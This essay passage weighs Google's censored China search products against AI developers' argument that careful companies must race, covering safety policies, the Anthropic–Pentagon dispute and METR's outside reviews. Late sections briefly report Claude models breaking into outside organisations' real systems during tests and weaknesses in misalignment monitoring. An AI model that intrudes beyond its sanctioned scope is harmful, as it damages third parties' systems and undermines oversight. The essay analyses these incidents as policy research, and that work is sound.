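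Some employees remained suspicious. In March 2019 they reported finding about 900 changes to Dragonfly's code between December and February, but Google dismissed the report as "wholly inaccurate speculation" (TechSpot, 2019). That month the acting defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff criticised Google's work in China before a Senate committee (Hawley, 2019, *Letter to Sundar Pichai, Chief Executive Officer of Google*). On 16 July Bhatia finally told the Senate, "We have terminated Project Dragonfly." When BuzzFeed News (2019) asked whether Google was ruling out ever launching a censored search app in China, a spokesperson said only that it had no plans to and that nobody was working on one.

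Google's leaders decided to end google.cn only after an attack on the company, and they gave their reasons. They gave no reason for stopping Dragonfly, and had shown no sign of wanting to stop it before the leak. Google did not say in either case that it had changed its mind after comparing what Chinese users would gain with what they would lose. One employee told The Intercept that Beaumont's ideal was for most people to learn of Dragonfly "the day it launched". If that had happened, opponents would have faced a working service with users, staff and revenue to protect. Google had such a service in google.cn, and took four years to stop censoring it.

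## AI developers who give the same reason for racing

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. Google never set this kind of limit for google.cn. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitment to pause with a set of plans and conditional promises, partly because of what its competitors might do.

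### Anthropic's pause and its competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others pressed on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. In this form of the argument, "them" is any rival company with weaker protections, and Anthropic names none.

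Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company probably could not implement some safeguards alone. A report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

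These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic could have met its old standards, but they do not by themselves justify dropping the pause. The old policy already required Anthropic to stop if safeguards were out of reach, so the company needed the argument about competitors to explain why stopping would be worse. One executive made that argument to TIME, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

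The new policy says when Anthropic would still hold back. Two of its promises apply to "highly capable" models, which means roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
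- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Suppose that Anthropic is a month ahead of two rivals, one cautious and one reckless. It has no significant lead, and not all its competitors are safe, so it has not promised to delay. This situation is what worries people most about AI racing, in which companies develop more capable AI quickly to keep up with or stay ahead of one another. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but it would use its own judgment to decide at the time.

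Anthropic can point to some evidence that its presence has improved its rivals' behaviour. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish such frameworks. Google similarly claimed in 2006 that its presence would improve the Chinese search market.

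Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also used the argument to justify seeking investment from Gulf states. In a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025, he conceded that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he argued that the region had a vast amount of capital, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. Here "them" meant the rival companies that could draw on Gulf money if Anthropic did not. He wanted purely financial investment that gave the investors no leverage over the company.

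### OpenAI's reckless rival and Google's democracies

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 that it may adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and that its adjustment would not meaningfully add to them. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

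The requirement to announce the change would let outsiders object. But the promise to remain more protective than the rival sets no minimum standard, which is also the weakness of Google's comparison of itself with Baidu. Protection therefore depends mostly on the condition about not adding to the risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

OpenAI had earlier made an unusually direct promise to stop racing. Its 2018 charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The promise implies that a race is pointless if the likely winner is trustworthy, but it depends on OpenAI being willing to describe a competitor as value-aligned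 and safety-conscious.

Fortune (2025) reported that Google revised its AI principles on 4 February 2025, removing promises not to use the technology for weapons or surveillance. In *Responsible AI*, a post explaining the revision, Google described a global competition for leadership in AI and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". In this version of the argument, "them" evidently means governments that are not democracies, and China is the obvious candidate. Google doesn't say in the passage at what point it would stop.

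The promises Google removed dated from 2018. It had made them after the outcry over its drone-footage contract with the Pentagon, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement from the American privacy group EPIC. That year, Google also promised not to build technologies that undermine human rights, and reporters discovered it was building Dragonfly. EPIC objected that the new wording was vague and would let Google work on military weapons and surveillance.

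Someone who agrees that democracies should lead could still share that objection. The claim supports helping democratic governments stay ahead, but it does not show that they need every use of AI a company might sell them. A democracy can also turn surveillance on its own citizens. Amodei made this point in a January 2026 essay, where he called for a hard line against "AI abuses within democracies".

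### What the critics say

Some critics argue that this reasoning helps create the race it describes. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it makes rivals feel insecure and makes cooperation harder. If a company tells its government that a rival must not win, the rival has a reason to speed up, which then seems to confirm the company's warning.

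*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, had already described how a race could become more dangerous. In the model, several teams with different levels of skill compete to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take, and taking more care slows it down. The first team to finish wins, and the chance of a disaster depends on how careful that team was. A team that cares only about finishing first will cut precautions whenever this might move it ahead, but a team that would be almost as happy to see a rival win safely has much less reason to do so.

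In this model, adding another team or increasing hostility between teams can raise the danger. Both results weaken the case for a safety-minded company to join a race because it distrusts the others. Information about rivals' progress can also raise the danger, because two teams that know they are almost level have a strong reason to cut corners on safety, whereas teams that know nothing about each other's progress may take more care. But Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead requires it to know how close its competitors are.

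The model leaves out much of what Anthropic says it contributes. The teams in the model cannot publish safety research, set an example that rivals copy, or persuade a legislature to bind everyone. If those effects are large, a careful newcomer could make the race safer even though it adds a competitor. Anthropic's evidence that other companies copied its policy counts in its favour. However, its published assessment covers what the policy achieved, and these critics would also want to know how much its AI models have sped up its rivals.

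A different objection is that every competitor can make the argument. Three companies can each sincerely believe that they are the most careful and conclude that they must not fall behind the other two. At least two of them are wrong about being the most careful, but their reasoning seems just as good to them, so outsiders learn little from hearing a company make the argument.

People could learn more from evidence about how the companies differ. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish reports on the risks of its models and, in certain circumstances, to have outside experts review them. If its rivals did the same, people could compare the companies' safeguards instead of relying on each company's opinion of itself. This would only partly answer the objection, because a company could prove that it was the most careful and still be taking risks that nobody should take.

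Anthropic and OpenAI gave an example of the problem in early 2026, when they disagreed over working for the Pentagon and each maintained that its own terms were the responsible ones.

### Anthropic's conditions for working with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed.

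In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on weapons and surveillance. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for weapons, where mistakes could be so grave. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. A better model might be reliable enough for weapons, but it would make the surveillance problem worse.

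Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, so it was asking the Pentagon to promise to follow them.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense), met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with labeling it a supply chain risk.

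On 26 February Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The company said that removing the limits would erode its founding purpose. It had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic uses the argument about worse rivals to explain why it builds powerful AI, but it did not accept the argument as a reason to do this work.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people should decide such matters, not technology executives. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted officers to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Few people would want a private company to have a say in the middle of a battle. But Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and declining to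 sell something is different from deciding how an army fights. The Pentagon could have bought its AI elsewhere, as Anthropic suggested.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including those unrelated to defence. The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

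### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. It won nearly all its claims in California. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process, and gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. The court found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. It also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

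The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

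On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

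### Who took the work

Hegseth was right about the other vendors. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified network. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies on 1 May, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The agreements cover "lawful operational use". The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms*, which did not count Oracle, concluded that any company that limits military use will lose its place to one that does not.

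That goes a little too far, because OpenAI said it had set limits too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon agreed with the company's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force, and "reflects them in law and policy". OpenAI (2026) claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

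Amodei told his staff in an internal memo that the safety measures in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". Anthropic's position on surveillance helps explain his complaint. If existing law does not cover what AI makes possible, a limit based on that law will not protect people from it. OpenAI partly met this concern on 2 March, when it added language to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The new language ruled out domestic surveillance of Americans using personal data bought from commercial sources, and required a separate agreement for intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency.

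Anthropic's refusal may have helped bring about that addition by drawing attention to the issue, though OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles clear. If so, the refusal achieved something even though another company took the work. It also won some support from competitors. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

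The government found Anthropic harder to replace than Hegseth had suggested. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work, and gave government partners access to it. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it. According to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun using it less than two months after the president ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

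## How far the Google precedent applies to AI racing

Brenkert, Monge and Santoro were judging a search engine, not AI developers, so applying their tests to AI racing is a new analysis that they might partly reject. The tests depend on facts about google.cn that may not hold for AI, such as how much harm the company added and whether outsiders could check what it did.

### Whether one more developer speeds up the rest

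Brenkert judged google.cn permissible largely because he thought its filter added little to the government's own censorship. There is also no sign that Google's arrival made Baidu censor more. A new AI developer, however, may make its rivals move faster, which would increase the danger it gives as its reason for taking part.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a careful company can move the whole industry towards better practice, and that it has the most influence when it is ahead. But he accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He doesn't estimate by how much.

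The harm from speeding up the race could easily be larger than the benefit of having a careful company in the lead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless company with no serious competitor would build a dangerous model in 24 months. A careful company enters the race, and competition for customers and investors cuts the careless company's time to 18 months. The careful company reaches the same level of capability in 15. It can truthfully say that a careful company had the most powerful AI for three months. But the careless company's model arrives six months sooner than it otherwise would have, which leaves everyone six months less to prepare for it.

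The timing of recent releases fits this picture. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, remarks that these companies were calling for a brake on frontier AI at the time. But a model takes months to build, so all three companies might have been ready that autumn anyway. Internal records would be better evidence if they showed that a company brought a launch forward or cut a test short because of a rival.

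Companies can also help their rivals by revealing what works. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also has an unreleased system that its risk report calls "Model 2". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that fear of accelerating others is one possible reason for holding it back.

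American companies and security agencies also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If they are right, each new American model directly helps the rivals its maker says it must beat. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, credits its own technical innovations instead. 佘 adds that Moonshot improved Kimi further after the American companies strengthened their defences against distillation.

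A developer's models can also do harm that has nothing to do with rivals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the real computer systems of outside organisations during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it online. Baidu would often have hidden the same pages that google.cn hid, but Anthropic could not tell the owners of those systems that another company's model would have broken in anyway.

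None of this measures how much any one developer has sped up the others. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's call to slow down. That finding describes Anthropic's own pace in October, only a month after Amodei's call. But an AI developer can't ask others to assume that it adds almost nothing to the race, as Brenkert could assume about Google's effect on Chinese censorship.

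### A rival about three months behind

When google.cn opened, Baidu was already larger than Google in China and already filtered its search results. AI developers most often name China or an authoritarian state as the rival, but on public evidence the Chinese companies are behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

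The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November. Earlier open models were 71 to 130 days behind at release, so there is no clear sign that the American lead is growing.

Other measurements differ somewhat. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reports index scores from October in which Kimi scored 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of three other leading American models at 53. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the shorter lag may understate how far behind the open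 models are. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

A gap of a few months makes it believable that powerful AI will arrive whether or not any one American company builds it, which supports the premise that the harm will happen anyway. But it weakens the premise about displacement. A person using google.cn for a search was not using Baidu for that search. When Anthropic releases a model, Moonshot can still release its equal three months later, and people who want a model with fewer safeguards can wait for it.

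A careful AI developer therefore has to displace its rivals less directly, by changing how they behave. Amodei says, for example, that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it is his own account, and he names no company that changed.

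Competition with China is also a poor explanation for the race among American companies, which are each other's nearest competitors. Wanting to keep an authoritarian state from winning doesn't give a company a reason to beat OpenAI by a month. A developer may need to win revenue from American rivals to stay ahead of China, but it could stay in business at a slower pace if those rivals slowed down too.

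### What outsiders can check

Human Rights Watch tested google.cn by typing addresses and search terms into it, and anyone who doubted the results could repeat the test. But an AI developer's claim to be careful mostly concerns things the public can't see, such as how it trains its models and whether it would notice if one misbehaved.

In October 2026, three METR researchers examined one such claim, Anthropic's statement that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said this was probably true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment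 with any confidence, and they were not sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Non-public examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Access has since improved. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with no company veto over their risk analysis. But Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information and used it heavily in the November assessment, so METR could tell readers only that evidence was missing and roughly what kind.

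The missing evidence can matter. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

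Racing makes it harder to check a company's claim that it must race because it is safer than its rivals. The company owes the public evidence for that claim, but it can withhold the evidence on the grounds that rivals would learn from it. Google did not have this problem, since publishing its blocklist would not have helped Baidu build a better search engine.

Outside review has still helped uncover problems. In the spring, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic discovered the fourth of its break-ins while collecting records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

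Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says flatly that it is not. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges observes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, though its criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it does not simply side with the company.

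Even a perfect review of one company would not show whether it is better than its rivals, which is what "better us than them" claims. Citizen Lab could test that claim for search by running the same queries on four engines. For AI, one set of evaluators would need similar access to several companies, including the rival people fear.

### Mistakes that a company cannot take back

When Google stopped censoring, the pages it had hidden returned to its results at once, though the Firewall remained. People had lost four years of access to those pages, but the loss stopped growing. Yahoo's conduct was much harder to undo, because an apology could not restore the years Shi Tao spent in prison.

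Some of the harms AI developers fear could not be undone. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, shutting the model down afterwards would not stop an epidemic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, though it judges that the company's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from either kind of threat when its own staff are using the models.

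Joining the AI race is also harder to undo. Google could close google.cn and leave the Chinese market much as it would have been if Google had never entered. An AI developer that drops out after five years can't reverse how much it has sped up its competitors or take back the techniques they have learned from it.

Google promised to reconsider but set no test for doing so, and it took four years to act. The delay did harm, but mostly of a kind that stopping could end. Amodei makes a similar promise about his belief that AI can be built safely: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". When the harm may be irreversible, though, a company has to stop on a warning, before there is any harm to observe, so it needs to decide in advance what counts as a warning. Anthropic's early-warning thresholds are meant to do this, so it is worrying that the company and its evaluators could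 disagree about whether its models had already crossed one.

### A code, a law or an agreement with China

A joint refusal by the American search companies would have left Baidu censoring, and the Global Network Initiative could not bind it either.

AI developers have a better chance of acting together, because most of the leading ones are American and a single legislature could bind them. The voluntary measures of 2026 are modest. In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. The final version cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). A voluntary framework for reviewing models followed in August, but it was kept private, unlike the Global Network Initiative's guidelines. Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*,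 reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

Three proposals in Congress go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. None is law. The White House has meanwhile given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

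Amodei now supports limits on the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed placing evaluators inside each company, having industry and democratic governments set the pace jointly, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. In November he set out five principles for a law, including a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely.

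A law of this kind would remove much of the reason for racing other American companies. It would not bind Moonshot, so the measured gap limits how much American companies can slow down without losing the lead. If China is three months behind and keeps its pace, that limit is about three months in total. A longer slowdown would need Chinese agreement, export controls that work, or a judgment that safety is worth more than the lead. So far the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents but have not agreed on pace.

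In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set the terms. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition, has made a profit for two consecutive quarters and is preparing to go public. A slowdown agreed among the companies could benefit the leader. That is a stronger reason to have a regulator set the terms than to doubt the proposal itself, which would be just as good or bad if a company in fifth place had made it.

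### One developer under Brenkert's and Monge's tests

Alder, a hypothetical developer, believes that advanced AI could kill a great many people, thinks it is more careful than its rivals, and keeps up with them so that none of them builds advanced AI first. The table lists what Alder would have to show to meet Brenkert's four criteria and then Monge's two conditions.

| Test | What Alder would have to show |
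|---|---|
| Fairness | Its rivals take the same risks, and slowing down alone would do it serious and lasting damage |
| Harm | A catastrophe is less likely with Alder in the race than without it, after counting how much it speeds up the others |
| Integrity | It is open about the compromise and has given up money or its lead to keep its principles |
| Mitigation | It has looked for a way out of the race, and its safeguards work |
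| Intention to minimise complicity | It works for rules that would bind everyone, including itself |
| Openness about the interests harmed | It tells the people at risk, customers or not, what it is risking |

Alder easily passes half of the fairness test, because its rivals are also racing and have little ground to complain. But an AI race also endangers people who have never used a chatbot, which makes it similar to Kavka's example of the lift full of children. Alder would also have to distinguish survival from growth, since a company with a very large market ahead of it might slow down, earn less and still survive.

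Alder differs most from Google on the harm criterion. Brenkert could say that google.cn did not directly threaten anyone's life, but Alder itself has said that its industry does. Alder could still meet the criterion if its presence lowered the risk, but to show this it would need an estimate of what would happen without it, and METR doesn't attempt one in its reviews.

The best evidence of the company's integrity is what it has given up. Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies, and Amodei argued about Anthropic on these terms in October, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the exchange. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, the end of the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei answered with his own list, including strict biological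 safeguards, the delayed release of a model and the clash with the Pentagon, and said that the draft bill could have been handled better. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sacrificed a good deal through these choices, though he thinks other considerations compelled it to make several of them. Both lists can be accurate. Brenkert allowed that a company's integrity could be "sullied" and survive, so one broken commitment would not show that Alder lacked integrity, but a habit of breaking commitments when they became burdensome would.

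Mitigation requires safeguards that work in practice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, mentions that a gap in Anthropic's automatic screening for chemical and biological weapons went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap and downgraded its earlier assessment, as an honest company should. But Alder could not claim that a safeguard had reduced the danger if it might have been off for most of a year.

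Monge's conditions fit Alder badly because she wrote them for companies that contribute to somebody else's wrong. No government orders Alder to build a model that might escape its control. If the model escapes, Alder is mainly responsible for the harm. It can claim to be merely complicit only for its part in keeping the race going. Even there, Monge thought some wrongs, such as torture, were too grave to assist, and a risk of mass death may be among them.

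Her first condition is still a useful test of sincerity. If Alder races only because others do, it should welcome a strict law that slows everyone down. A company that publicly supports pacing while its lobbyists weaken the bill would be hard to distinguish from one that simply wants to win.

### When the worse actor's victory would be a catastrophe

The racers' best reply accepts most of these differences and argues that they strengthen the case for taking part. If Google had stayed out of China, some people would have found fewer independent pages about Tibet, whereas if careful developers stay out of AI, a careless company or a dictatorship might gain control of the most powerful technology there is, perhaps permanently. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," Amodei writes. On this view, it would be self-indulgent to stay out just to avoid complicity.

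Moral philosophy gives the reply some support. Walzer's later, stricter limit on dirty hands rules out google.cn but might well allow AI racing. The choice to race also looks less like George's decision about a job and more like Jim's decision in front of the soldiers.

But Jim knows what the captain will do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk of a catastrophe is 20 percent if the careless rival wins and 5 percent if Alder does. If Alder stays out, the rival wins. If Alder enters and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 12.5 percent. When the catastrophe is the death of millions, a reduction of that size could justify a great deal. Now suppose that the closer race makes both companies cut corners, raising the risks to 28 percent and 14 percent. The average is then 21 percent, slightly higher than if Alder had stayed out.

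The size of the catastrophe doesn't determine whether Alder lowers or raises the risk. A larger catastrophe makes entering the race more valuable if Alder lowers it, and more harmful if Alder raises it. People who cooperate to prevent something worse have usually been wrong in their predictions, so Green's warning about them applies more strongly here than it did to Google.

The reply is strongest when the rival is a government that would use AI to make its power permanent, and much weaker when the rival is another American company with slightly looser safeguards. It is an argument against stopping alone, so it gives Alder no reason to oppose a slowdown that also binds its rivals.

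Google's history covers one company in one market under one government's rules, so it can't show how often companies that make the "better us than them" argument turn out to be right. Nobody knows how Chinese search would have developed without google.cn. Dragonfly, Google's later plan to return, kept few of the safeguards that Google had promised in 2006, but that does not prove that Anthropic or OpenAI will abandon theirs. Google also never faced a rival whose victory would have been final. Baidu won the Chinese search market, but Google could still plan another attempt eight years after closing google.cn.
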